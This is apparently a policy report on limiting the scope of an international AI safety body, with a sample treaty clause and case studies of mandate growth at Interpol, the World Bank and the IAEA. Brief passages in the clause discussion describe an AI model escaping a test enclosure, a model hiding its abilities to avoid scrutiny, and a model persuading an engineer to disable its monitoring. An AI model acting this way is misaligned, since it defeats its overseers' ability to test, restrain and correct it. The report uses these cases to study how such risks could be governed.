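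This is why the draft treaty also restricts research. It covers work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification, including the design of more efficient AI chips. For the most dangerous topics, it bans even teaching and publishing. It leaves medical and other specialised research unrestricted. Although the treaty addresses a single danger, it regulates chip factories and university teaching, and the term "materially" is less precise than the treaty's numerical limits.

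Numerical limits also have to be kept current, and if they define what a treaty covers, whoever updates them can change its scope. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change a limit for thirty days if delay posed a security risk. California is more cautious and leaves the decision to its legislature. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of "frontier model", but this review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk".

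Computing power is more useful for deciding which models to examine first than for defining what the treaty covers. A definition based on it would include large harmless models and exclude small dangerous ones, and a government could not tell from it whether the body's mandate extends to speech.

### Effects across borders

Limiting a treaty to risks that cross borders would exclude very little on its own, although the test seems natural because the argument for an international body rests on dangers that one country cannot handle alone. Most AI services have foreign users, and a forged video reaches other countries within minutes. China's standards committee already lists American export controls on chips among AI's inherent risks, and these would also meet the test because they clearly affect other countries.

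A test that requires harm to cross borders can also exclude too much. A pathogen may start in one town, and a body that had to wait until it reached a second country would respond late. Drafters can avoid this by covering harm that could spread to other countries. They can also exclude trade disputes and foreign news by requiring physical harm abroad, rather than just any effect. With these changes, the test serves one useful purpose, leaving purely domestic accidents to each country's own regulators.

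### An illustrative scope clause

The following clause is this report's own illustration. No government has proposed it.

> 1. The Organisation shall deal only with the risk that:
>
> (a) an AI system will give people who act without a government's authority material help, beyond what public sources offer, in making or using a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; or
>
> (b) the people who operate an AI system will lose the ability to correct, restrain or shut it down.
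>
> 2. A risk falls within paragraph 1 only if the event could cause death or serious physical injury to more than 1,000 people, some of them outside the state where it began.

The clause combines a closed list with tests for size and cross-border harm. The figure of 1,000 is a placeholder. Property damage does not count, which keeps out most financial disputes but also excludes a runaway system that caused a country huge financial losses and killed few people. The clause sets no threshold for computing power, so members could set one for inspections and revise it without changing the body's purpose.

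Five cases show how the wording would work, alongside the two existing legal texts.

| Case | SB 53 | EU code | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack by an AI agent | Covered if nobody meaningfully supervises the agent and the harm is large enough | Covered | Covered only if the operators may lose the ability to stop it and many could die |
| Escape from a test, little damage | Probably not a reportable incident | Companies track it as a near miss | Depends on "could" |
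| Mass persuasion | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| AI in nuclear command | Lawful federal activity excluded | Outside, if purely military | Covered only if the operators may lose the ability to override it |
| AI-written calls to riot | Not on the list | Possibly, as violent or radicalising content | Not covered if a person directs the system |

Whether the clause covers a cyberattack depends on the words "lose the ability". If a criminal gang directs an AI agent and can switch it off at any time, the attack falls outside the clause even if hospitals lose power and patients die. That result is harsh, but it keeps the body out of most hacking disputes between the United States and China. The wording also gives a government caught hacking a reason to claim that it lost control of its agent, which would present a hostile act as an accident and bring it before the body. To test that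 claim, the staff would need the operator's logs, which the government would be reluctant to hand over.

Existing rules differ in how they treat incidents like Kimi K3's escape from its British test enclosure in August 2026. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer can be reportable without any injury, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The EU code is broader because it requires companies to take account of near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise".

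Under the illustrative clause, the escape is evidence about the risk in paragraph 1(b), so members would argue instead about the word "could" in paragraph 2. One member will say that a model able to leave one enclosure could leave a stronger one and do enormous harm. Another will say that this model had no means of killing anybody. The treaty could replace "could" with "has shown in tests that it can", but then a model that hides its abilities would avoid scrutiny. Members might accept "could" for a body that only studies incidents, but insist on test results before the body may inspect or publicly name a company.

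**Mass persuasion.** Persuasion is in neither branch of the list, so the word "only" excludes it, even if it changes an election. The body could still study persuasion as a means to a listed risk. If a model talked an engineer into turning off its monitoring, the body could study how, because the subject would be the loss of the ability to restrain the model.

Without the words "who act without a government's authority", paragraph 1(a) would cover any AI system that helped a state's own forces use a nuclear weapon, and no nuclear power would sign. Those words also exclude a government's secret weapons programme, which other treaties would have to deal with. Paragraph 1(b) still covers a launch system that its crew might be unable to override. It does not cover an officer who believes a false alarm from a system that is working normally and has an off switch, which may be the likelier route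 to disaster. The Future Society's list of unacceptable risks includes military escalation as a whole. A clause that broad would cover that case, but it would also give an international staff a claim to inspect a state's most secret systems.

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write calls for attacks on a minority, and mobs in two countries kill 2,000 people. The case would meet both the size test and the cross-border test, so only the closed list of risks would exclude it. If an agent that nobody could stop wrote the messages, the case would be covered, but the body's job would be to stop the agent, and it would not need to decide whether the messages amounted to incitement.

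"Could" is the easiest word in the clause to interpret too broadly, since almost any malfunction could lead to mass death if enough else went wrong. But the list confines the clause to weapons and runaway systems, however broadly members interpret "could".

Paragraph 1(b) would be more dangerous if it said only "loss of control", because Chinese officials could then read the term in the wider sense used in their own framework, which also covers the spread of knowledge. A censor might still exploit the word "correct" by arguing that a foreign chatbot's account of Taiwan is an error that its operators fail to correct. But the clause concerns the operators' ability to correct errors, and a company that declines to change an answer still has that ability.

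The word "operate" matters for a similar reason. If the clause referred to developers instead, it would put every open-weight model under the body's mandate, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people run. Each person who runs a copy can normally still turn it off.

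## How do international bodies outgrow their mandates, even when the text forbids it?

The new body's members and staff will decide what words such as "could" and "operate" mean in practice, however carefully drafters choose them. Many older bodies have taken on new subjects or powers while their founding treaties stayed almost the same.

### Seven routes to a wider mandate

Formal amendment is the most visible way to expand a mandate and probably the least important. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) lists five amendments to the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) between 1960 and 1994. They enlarged its executive board or changed its budget cycle, and none gave it a new subject. Amending that constitution takes a two-thirds vote in the assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of the member states, so a government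 that opposes a new task has years to organise resistance.

Members can get the same result faster by agreeing to reinterpret the existing text. Interpol, through which national police forces share information, has a constitution that forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". Until 1994 it treated genocide and war crimes as falling under this ban. That year, without any change to the ban's wording, its General Assembly approved cooperation with the new UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. INTERPOL's *Repository of Practice* (2024), a guide compiled by the organisation's staff, counts this as one of two significant changes in how Interpol applies the ban.

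Third, courts can find that a body has powers its treaty never mentions. Fourth, a new practice can become accepted because nobody contests it. Under the UN Charter, important decisions of the Security Council need the "concurring votes" of its five permanent members. From the 1940s the Council counted a permanent member's abstention as concurrence, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted this. That example concerns a voting rule, but a body's tasks can grow the same way. If staff publish a report on a new subject and no member objects, such reports can become part of the body's normal work after some years.

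Donors can also change what a body does by paying for particular work. In 2011 FIFA, football's world governing body, promised Interpol 20 million euros over ten years for training against match-fixing and corruption in sport. Match-fixing is an ordinary crime, so the programme was within Interpol's mandate, but police chiefs spending their own money would probably have given it lower priority. Interpol suspended the agreement in 2015, after American prosecutors charged FIFA officials with corruption. The WHO depends far more on donors. In the early 2020s, roughly four-fifths of its funds came from voluntary contributions, most of which donors tied to particular programmes.

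Staff sometimes start a task and ask for permission afterwards. Interpol's secretariat introduced interim measures that let police cooperate against people charged with belonging to a terrorist organisation, and its General Assembly endorsed them in 2004. By then, refusing would have ended measures that police forces were already using.

Finally, a crisis can make it hard for members to refuse a body new powers. In autumn 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and British and French vetoes blocked the Security Council. The General Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November. Two days later it asked Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to plan an international force, and on 7 November it approved his description of the force's functions. No state voted against any of the resolutions that set up the force, although the Charter nowhere mentions peacekeeping troops. The objections came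 later, when members were billed for it. Several of the seven routes combined in this case, since the members were in a hurry, the secretariat wrote the plan and some of the money was voluntary.

### What the judges allowed and refused

Implied powers are powers that a body's treaty does not state but that the body needs to fulfil its purposes. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly then asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury. The Charter did not address this.

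The judges first concluded that the UN was a legal person, because its founders had given it organs, special tasks and rights against its own members. They then reasoned that it could not carry out those tasks effectively if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. The UN also sent people to dangerous places, and an agent who relied on his own government for protection might lose his independence from it. The judges therefore found that the UN had the power to bring claims "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

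All the judges agreed that the UN could claim for damage to itself. They held by eleven to four that it could also claim for the harm to the victim or his family, and by ten to five that such a claim must rest on a breach of duties owed to the UN.

Judge Green Hackworth, one of the four dissenters, thought that the only implied powers were those needed to exercise powers the treaty already stated. The majority inferred them from the UN's purposes and functions. For a narrow AI body, a stated power to inspect registered models would imply only a few minor powers, such as hiring interpreters, while the purpose of preventing loss of control could imply almost any power, including inspecting models that nobody has registered.

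The second case arose after the Soviet Union, France and other states refused to pay their shares of the cost of the Egyptian force and a larger one in the Congo. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the General Assembly may divide among all members. Opponents argued that only the Security Council could take "action" to keep the peace. The court replied that "action" in the relevant article meant coercion, whereas the force had entered Egypt with Egypt's consent.

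The International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to five that members had to share the costs. Its reasoning included a general test, under which spending counts as a UN expense if it serves one of the UN's purposes. When the UN can reasonably call an action appropriate for such a purpose, the Court presumes that the UN acted within its powers. The expense may still bind the UN even if the wrong organ approved it. The UN's founders had rejected proposals to give the Court the final say on what the Charter means, so each organ must, at least at first, judge its own jurisdiction.

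The majority relied partly on the Assembly's practice of setting aside money for unforeseen peace and security costs, which it had done every year since 1947, usually without a dissenting vote. Judge Percy Spender voted with the majority but disliked this argument. He thought a majority of member states could not gain a power the Charter withheld merely by using it repeatedly over a minority's objections. Although the opinion settled the legal question, the Soviet Union and France still did not pay. The dispute nearly paralysed the Assembly in 1964, and the following year the United States gave up trying to take away the debtors' votes.

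The 1996 case went the other way. In 1993 the WHO's assembly asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The WHO argued, plausibly, that prevention was the only remedy because no health service could cope with a nuclear explosion, and that its constitution allowed it to take "all necessary action" for health.

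A UN agency may put a legal question to the International Court of Justice only if the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. By eleven votes to three, the Court held that the WHO's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons did not meet this test. The WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for their use. But those effects are the same whether or not the use is legal, so the WHO didn't need to know about legality to do any of its work. None of the 22 functions in its constitution had enough connection with the question.

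The judges based this on the principle of speciality, the rule that an international body has only the powers its members gave it for its stated purposes. A power to address the legality of weapons was not a necessary implication of the WHO's purposes, and disarmament belonged to other parts of the UN. Past practice did not support such a power either, since earlier WHO reports had dealt only with health effects. The assembly had adopted its request by the required majority, but that vote could not give the WHO a power it lacked.

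On the same day, the International Court of Justice agreed by thirteen votes to one to answer a similar question from the General Assembly, whose remit is much wider than the WHO's (*Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1996). The judges could therefore answer the legal question, but the WHO was the wrong body to ask it.

The 1996 opinion is less reassuring for drafters than it looks. The WHO could still work on nuclear weapons, because they affect health, and lost only the ability to raise the question of their legality. By the same reasoning, an AI body that deals with weapons uplift could study anything that makes uplift more likely, perhaps including online forums where extremists gather. The judges also examined the WHO's powers only because their own right to answer its question depended on them. If the WHO had published its own view of the law instead, the matter might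 never have reached a court.

The opinion does support exclusion clauses on one point. It quotes a 1927 ruling on the commission that managed the Danube. Under that ruling, a body may exercise its functions fully "in so far as the Statute does not impose restrictions upon it". A clause that names a forbidden subject is such a restriction, so judges who followed this rule would find it hard to imply a power that contradicts the clause.

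### Why members let it happen

Political scientists have two main explanations for scope expansion. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney describe governments as principals who hire an international body as their agent. Governments delegate to save effort, to get expertise or to make their promises to one another believable. The agent has its own interests and knows more about its work than they do. Governments can control it by writing narrower instructions, choosing its staff, demanding reports or cutting its budget, but each of these takes time and money, and an agent is only useful if it has some freedom to act independently.

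Governments also have to act together to control an international body. If a new programme benefits a third of the members, they may be able to block a decision to end it, even though they could never have won a vote to create it. This helps explain why programmes that begin with voluntary funding or on staff initiative tend to survive.

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, in *Rules for the World* (2004), emphasize the staff's authority as experts. Officials decide how to classify a problem, and governments often accept the classification because the officials seem competent and impartial. The International Monetary Fund began by helping countries that could not pay for their imports. Its economists traced these crises to domestic budgets and then to banks and other institutions, so each disappointing programme gave them a reason to look further into the country's affairs. The UN refugee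 agency, founded for three years to help people displaced by events before 1951, became permanent and now also helps people who have never crossed a border. Governments wanted help with new refugees and the agency had the experience, so its staff did not have to deceive anyone to expand its role.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the body expands because members supervise it too little, closer monitoring should help. If members have adopted the staff's view of the problem, monitoring will help less, because they will judge the staff's reports by the staff's own categories. A government with no evaluators of its own would depend on an AI body to tell it which model behaviour counts as a step towards loss of control. The American, British and Chinese governments would depend on it less, since they have institutes that can test models.

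Neither account shows how often mandates grow, and numbers are scarce. *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), by Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks, tracks 76 international bodies from 1950 to 2010. Bodies with general purposes and open-ended treaties, such as the European Union, tended to add policy fields, while those founded for a particular task mostly stayed narrow. This is encouraging for a mandate limited to catastrophic risks, but the study counts broad policy fields, so it would miss a change like Interpol's move into war crimes.

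### The World Bank's ban on politics

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, has one of the best-known exclusion clauses in its founding treaty. Article IV, section 10 forbids the Bank and its officers from interfering in any member's political affairs or being influenced by a member's political character. It adds that "only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions".

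For decades the Bank used the clause to refuse requests. In the mid-1960s the UN General Assembly asked it to stop lending to Portugal, over its colonies, and to South Africa, over apartheid. The Bank cited section 10 and approved new loans to both in 1966. The clause had force, though its critics would say it protected the wrong governments.

Pressure from inside the World Bank changed how it interpreted its ban on political activity. Many of its loans to African countries had produced little, and in a 1989 report the Bank blamed a "crisis of governance". The obvious remedies, such as honest courts and audited budgets, looked political. In December 1990 the Bank's general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, argued in a legal memorandum that the Bank could address governance where this had a direct economic effect, for instance by supporting reform of the civil service, the law and the control of public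 money. He maintained that the Bank still could not favour a party, prefer one form of government or act on the foreign policy of its large shareholders.

The Bank took up corruption next. James Wolfensohn, who became its president in 1995, later said that the Bank's lawyers had warned him not to use the word. In October 1996 he used the phrase "cancer of corruption" in a speech to the annual meeting, and by the following September the Bank had an anti-corruption strategy. Officials justified it with the same reasoning, arguing that bribes waste loans and discourage investment. Nobody amended the treaty, and no court reviewed the change, because the treaty leaves questions about its meaning to the Bank's own executive directors and governors.

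Calling this a simple breach would be unfair, because a lender should not ignore theft, and the treaty also requires the Bank to ensure that borrowers use its loans for their intended purposes. But almost every political matter has some economic effect. Shihata wanted the effect to be direct and clear, but how direct is a matter of judgement, and the people who made that judgement worked for the Bank or sat on its board. In August 2023 the Bank paused new loans to Uganda over a harsh law against homosexuality, which it said contradicted its values, though values are not obviously an economic consideration. It resumed lending in 2025.

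The Bank's clause excludes certain motives but names hardly any specific activities. An AI treaty with the same design might forbid "political considerations" but permit anything relevant to catastrophic risk. A government could then argue that dissent leads to unrest, that unrest produces terrorists, and that terrorists may want pathogens. This argument is weaker than the one linking bribery to bad loans, but it has the same form.

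### Interpol's test for mixed cases

Interpol's ban is harder to argue around, because it covers any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character, whatever its purpose. It matters most for Red Notices, which ask police around the world to find and provisionally arrest a person, usually for extradition. A national police bureau requests the notice, and Interpol's secretariat checks it before sending it to the rest of the 196 members.

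Many cases are partly political, and since 1951 Interpol has asked whether the political or the ordinary criminal element predominates. It refuses notices for offences such as treason and espionage, which contain no ordinary crime. For mixed offences, reviewers look at the facts as well as the charge. They also consider who the person is, what other countries' police have said, what international law requires, how the case would affect Interpol's neutrality, and the general context.

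The INTERPOL guide illustrates this with examples. In one, a government seeks someone for "undermining State security", but the case concerns the bombing of a religious site that killed civilians. INTERPOL would usually allow the notice, because the deaths outweigh the political motive. In another, a government charges an opposition leader with "causing mass riots" after a disputed election, and INTERPOL would usually refuse. It would also refuse a murder charge against an air force pilot who had bombed enemy soldiers, because the bombing was part of a war.

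One example bears directly on weapons uplift. The unlicensed export of goods that could help build nuclear weapons looks like a military matter, but Interpol would usually allow a notice for it because the UN Security Council has required all states to control such exports. An obligation agreed elsewhere can thus take a subject out of the ban. According to the guide, decisions by Interpol's General Assembly have steadily narrowed what the ban covers, first for terrorism in 1984 and then for war crimes.

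The test has a large gap because Interpol does not weigh evidence or decide guilt, so a government can pursue a dissident by accusing them of an ordinary crime. The Belarusian filmmaker Andrei Hnyot joined the 2020 protests and then fled. In October 2023 Serbian border police arrested him on a Red Notice for tax evasion, and Verfassungsblog's *Repression Through Interpol* (2026) reports that he spent a year in detention. On paper, a request like this looks much like a genuine tax case.

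### Who enforces the ban, and how well?

Interpol has two main checks. Since 2016 a task force in the secretariat has reviewed notices before they go out and sometimes again later. People who believe Interpol holds improper data about them can also complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF), which can order Interpol to delete a notice. The CCF's seven members are independent of the secretariat, though the General Assembly elects them.

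Admissible requests to the commission rose from 975 in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF annual activity report for 2024* (2026). McHenry and Kamara (2025), in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*, told Interpol's members that about 60 per cent of the deletion requests decided in 2024 concerned data that broke the rules. This does not mean that most notices are improper, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain. Some of the data failed review only because the national police never answered the commission's questions. In the harder cases, which the commission decides in full session, it upheld the data 65 per cent of the time.

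In January 2026 the French investigative outlet Disclose and the BBC published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol files. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* reports that about 86,000 Red Notices were in circulation, fewer than a tenth of them public. In 2024 Interpol's task force identified 2,462 requests that broke the rules, and at least 322 people had their files removed after complaining. Russia had 4,817 active notices in September 2024, the most of any country, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026). Interpol's commission reviewed 194 files linked to Russia that year, and almost half failed the review.

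These figures show that the ban works to some extent. Without Article 3, reviewers would have had less reason to refuse many of those requests, and the people named in them would have had weaker grounds for complaint. But the remedy often comes too late. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, in July 2021 on a Chinese notice. Interpol cancelled the notice the next month, yet he spent 43 months in jail (Tatlow, 2026, *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*). Democracies can misuse the system too. Japan obtained a notice against the anti-whaling campaigner Paul Watson in 2012, and Interpol took until 2025 to accept that the case had political elements and delete the notice.

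States also move to whichever tool has the fewest checks. While Belarus was under extra supervision, its police listed the car of Veronika Tsepkalo, an opposition figure, as stolen in Interpol's database. Police at the border between Albania and Greece stopped her in August 2024 and seized the car. Interpol later removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from the database.

Interpol can take "corrective measures" against national bureaus that repeatedly break its rules. Its secretariat can correct or delete data, supervise a bureau or suspend the bureau's right to use the system, though Interpol's executive committee must approve any suspension longer than three months. Magri, Bromund and Grossman (2026), in *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL*, describe an unnamed country where 30 to 40 per cent of notices broke the rules over six months, many of them aimed at activists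 and critics. After supervision began, the rate reportedly fell to zero within two years. The three work on Interpol cases professionally and are severe critics of the organisation, so their evidence that the measures can succeed deserves some weight.

They object mainly to the secrecy. Interpol seldom says which countries are under measures, so other governments and courts cannot tell which notices to treat with more caution. Its officials answer that confidentiality keeps the country cooperating and avoids politicisation. Even specialists are unsure whether Russia is still under measures. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* explains that after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, staff in Lyon had to approve every notice from Moscow. The leaked files indicate that Interpol has since lifted these controls, and Magri told Tatlow only that this may be at least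 partly true.

Reform has been slow. The members voted more money for the commission in 2024, and four new staff arrived the following autumn. In November 2025 they amended the commission's statute but made only minor changes to the data rules. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026), in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute*, report that these amounted to deleting the article on notices for stolen works of art. A fuller review of the statute will take two to three years.

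Interpol's powers have kept growing. At the assembly in Hong Kong that opened on 30 November 2026, members voted unanimously to permanently adopt the Silver Notice, which helps police trace criminal assets. INTERPOL (2026) calls it the first new colour of notice in more than twenty years. Some countries had already been using it in a trial, so this functional expansion began in practice before the vote made it official. Ben Keith, a lawyer interviewed by Tatlow, supports tracing stolen money but warns that a Silver Notice is easier to get than a Red Notice and harder to remove. A dissident's bank account could stay frozen for months or years while the commission works through its backlog.

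An AI body barred from controlling content would also have to guard against disguised requests to do so. A government that wanted to silence exiles could report their chatbot as a source of weapons advice, and if the body's staff had no authority to test the model, they would have to rely on the government's description.

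## What does the International Atomic Energy Agency's growth from safeguards and safety into security show?

The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) limited it with a list of tasks that all concern atomic energy, rather than by naming subjects it must leave alone, as Interpol's founders did. The agency's history therefore shows how well a clear subject can limit a body without an exclusion clause. Altman, Guterres and others also took the IAEA as their model for an AI body.

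### The founding tasks

The IAEA's Statute dates from October 1956 and took effect in July 1957. Under it, the agency aims to enlarge atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world". The agency promotes peaceful uses by sharing information, training scientists and helping members obtain materials and equipment. It applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounts that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to military use. It also writes safety standards to protect health and property.

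Safeguards and safety standards apply automatically only to the agency's own operations and to projects it assists. They cover the rest of a country's nuclear industry only if that country asks, but states can promise one another in a separate treaty that they will ask. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. That treaty gave the agency most of its present inspection work without any amendment to the Statute.

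Safety, security and safeguards differ mainly in what might cause the harm. Safety concerns accidents, such as a failed pump that lets a reactor overheat. Security concerns deliberate acts by thieves, saboteurs or bribed guards. Safeguards concern the government itself, which might take plutonium from a power programme to build a bomb.

The Statute does not list security among the agency's functions, although its drafters had considered theft. Article IX requires the agency to protect material in its possession against unauthorised removal, sabotage and forcible seizure. The drafters expected the agency to hold large stocks of nuclear fuel for its members, but for decades it did not. Because this duty covers only the agency's own stocks, the drafters probably meant governments to guard everything else.

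### Safety after Chernobyl and Fukushima

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government kept silent until a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, IAEA members adopted two conventions. One obliges a state to report an accident whose radiation could affect other countries, and the other sets rules for requesting and giving help. A third, the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, requires countries with nuclear power plants to keep the regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power and to submit regular reports for the other parties to review.

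These duties bind the states that join the three conventions, but none of the conventions makes the agency's detailed safety standards compulsory or lets its experts enter a plant uninvited.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 led to fewer binding duties. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, proposed that IAEA experts check about one reactor in ten over three years. Governments weakened the proposal, and the action plan they approved that September only encouraged states to host such checks. Switzerland then tried to amend the 1994 convention to require that new plants prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding land. Governments could not agree on the amendment at a conference in February 2015 and instead adopted a declaration without legal force.

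The agency's advisory work grew much more than its legal powers. IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) covers transport, waste, uranium mining, decommissioning and emergency response as well as reactors. The founders had listed safety standards among the agency's tasks, so its functional scope grew within a subject already in the founding text. They had not listed security.

### How security entered

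In the 1970s the agency recognised that material under safeguards also needed guarding. This led to the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which mainly covered material in international transport. Carnegie Endowment (2017) points out that the Statute gives the agency a mandate for safeguards and safety but not for security, so political support for security work has depended on outside events.

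The largest of those events was the attack on the United States on 11 September 2001, but the agency was already working on security by then. The General Conference, in which all members sit, had passed a resolution on nuclear smuggling a year earlier. The IAEA secretariat's report, *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials*, is dated 14 August 2001, four weeks before the attacks.

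After the attacks, the secretariat reviewed all the agency's work that might help against nuclear terrorism and presented the results to the Board of Governors in November, according to a later account IAEA officials gave members. On 30 November the US Energy Secretary, Spencer Abraham, urged the Board to expand the agency's role, according to USINFO's *Abraham Remarks to IAEA on Nuclear Security* (2001). In March 2002 the Board approved a plan in principle. The plan covered eight areas, including guarding plants, detecting smuggled material and securing radioactive sources, according to Director General Mohamed ElBaradei in IAEA's *Excerpts from the Introductory Statement*.

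The IAEA (2002) put the plan's cost at $12 million a year, and proposed a further $20 million a year for urgent equipment. Members set up a Nuclear Security Fund for voluntary contributions instead of adding these sums to their compulsory dues, and money came in slowly. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA security* reported that countries had pledged only $4.6 million when the Board approved the plan. By the start of 2003, 22 countries and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, had pledged more than $12 million, of which the agency had received just under $8.5 million, according to the IAEA's *Action Plan on nuclear security* (2003).

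### What the opponents obtained

The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Security Summit and IAEA Advocating Much and Avoiding Specifics* describes strong opposition in the early 2000s to any IAEA involvement in security. Some governments considered guards, police and intelligence a purely national matter, and did not want foreigners to learn where their plants were weak. Many developing countries had joined for help with medicine, farming and electricity, and feared that security would take money from technical cooperation, the programme that provides this help.

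ElBaradei assured the Board that the new work would not "diminish the primary responsibility of the State on all matters of security", in remarks the IAEA published with the Board's decision. The Acronym Institute recorded that he also argued that every member, even one with no nuclear programme, would gain from better border controls and emergency response.

The resulting terms made concessions to both groups of opponents. The agency helps only on request, its security guidance is advisory, and the Board approves each multi-year plan. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) still starts from the principle that responsibility for security within a state "rests entirely with that State". The voluntary fund reassured countries that cared most about technical cooperation, because the new work would draw little from the regular budget.

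That compromise is still visible in the agency's accounts. The table uses 2026 figures, in millions of euros, from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and combines the four safety programmes into one row. The "Needs donors" column shows work that members have not funded through the regular budget, so the secretariat must look for outside money.

| Programme | Regular budget | Needs donors | Technical cooperation | Share that needs donors |
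|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 151.1 | 44.7 | 0 | 23% |
| Safety | 30.4 | 16.3 | 34.1 | 20% |
| Security | 7.3 | 43.0 | 0 | 85% |

Security receives less than 2 per cent of the agency's operational regular budget. It receives no money from technical cooperation, which funds all four safety programmes. The donor figures are targets, so actual spending may be lower.

Most of the opposition to the agency's security role has faded. Members first disputed whether the mandate covered security but now universally accept that it does, according to Trevor Findlay, a scholar of the agency whose view is summarised in APLN's *The IAEA’s Critical Role in Nuclear Security*. The 26 donors to the fund between 2020 and 2024 included the United States, Russia and China, according to the IAEA's *Contributions*.

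The argument over money continues. In July 2026 Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) complained that safeguards absorb most of the regular budget and leave technical cooperation dependent on extra contributions. Verification takes 39 per cent of the operational budget, the largest share but less than half. Iran also has an obvious motive to complain, since it has been a main target of inspections. But the complaint shows why a new function that needed compulsory dues would have met more resistance in 2002.

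Reliance on donors has also left the security work vulnerable. *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials* (Holgate, 2025) describes nuclear security as in "a phase of regression" following the end of the leaders' summits on the subject in 2016. Compulsory dues are not always reliable either. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the agency's annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. Director General Rafael Grossi has warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon.

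### An amendment stuck since 1999

Members could have amended the Statute to include security. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members under their own constitutional procedures. A member that objects to an amendment may leave the agency.

Three amendments enlarged the Board, in 1963, 1973 and 1989. Another, which the General Conference approved on 1 October 1999, would add eight seats to the present 35, according to VCDNP (2025), a research centre in Vienna. IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances by June 2025, out of the 120 then needed. Niger and Senegal have since accepted the amendment, bringing the total to 70, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. The United States, Russia and China have not accepted it.

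The number of acceptances required rises with the membership. Twenty countries joined in the decade to 2025, which raised the threshold by about 13, while only eight members accepted the amendment. The amendment was therefore further from taking effect in 2025 than ten years earlier.

This amendment also has the unusual condition that members must first agree on a list assigning every country to a region. The list needs approval from 90 per cent of those voting in both the Board and the General Conference. In 2023 Kazakhstan listed 17 members that belonged to no regional group, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023).

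The hard amendment rule may have pushed growth into other channels, and the budget offers a small but clear example. A second amendment from 1999, whose acceptances are listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute*, would replace annual budgets with two-year ones, but it has not taken effect either. The secretariat now writes a two-year programme anyway, and members formally approve the money one year at a time.

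The evidence is weaker for security. The Board was certainly faster, approving the plan six months after the attacks, whereas even the fastest amendment took more than a year. But the 1999 amendment stalled over Board seats, for which members compete directly, so that delay does not show that a security amendment would have failed. Supporters also had little reason to propose one, since the Board could approve a plan by majority vote and donors could pay for it.

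The amendment rule probably affected the form of the security work more than whether it happened. The agency could offer advice and training under a Board decision, but binding duties for states required a separate treaty, and that route was also slow. In 2005 the parties to the physical protection convention agreed to extend it to nuclear plants and to material within their own borders, but the change took effect only in May 2016. According to an IAEA release republished by Energy Jobline (2025), the convention and its amendment are still the only binding international undertakings on physical protection.

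### A nuclear plant in a war

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022. The Statute has no provision for a power station under military occupation. Two days before the seizure, Grossi had set out seven pillars of nuclear safety and security in wartime, including undamaged buildings, staff who can work without undue pressure, and a secure outside power supply. IAEA experts reached the plant on 1 September 2022, and the agency then kept a rotating team there.

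The legal basis was conventional, because Ukraine had asked for help and the Statute lets the agency apply its safety standards at a state's request. The agency's response was much less conventional. In an article for *G7 France*, Grossi describes speaking to the leaders of both countries and arranging several ceasefires so that crews could repair power lines. Damage to a line or substation far from the plant can endanger it, because reactor fuel needs cooling even after a shutdown and the pumps need electricity.

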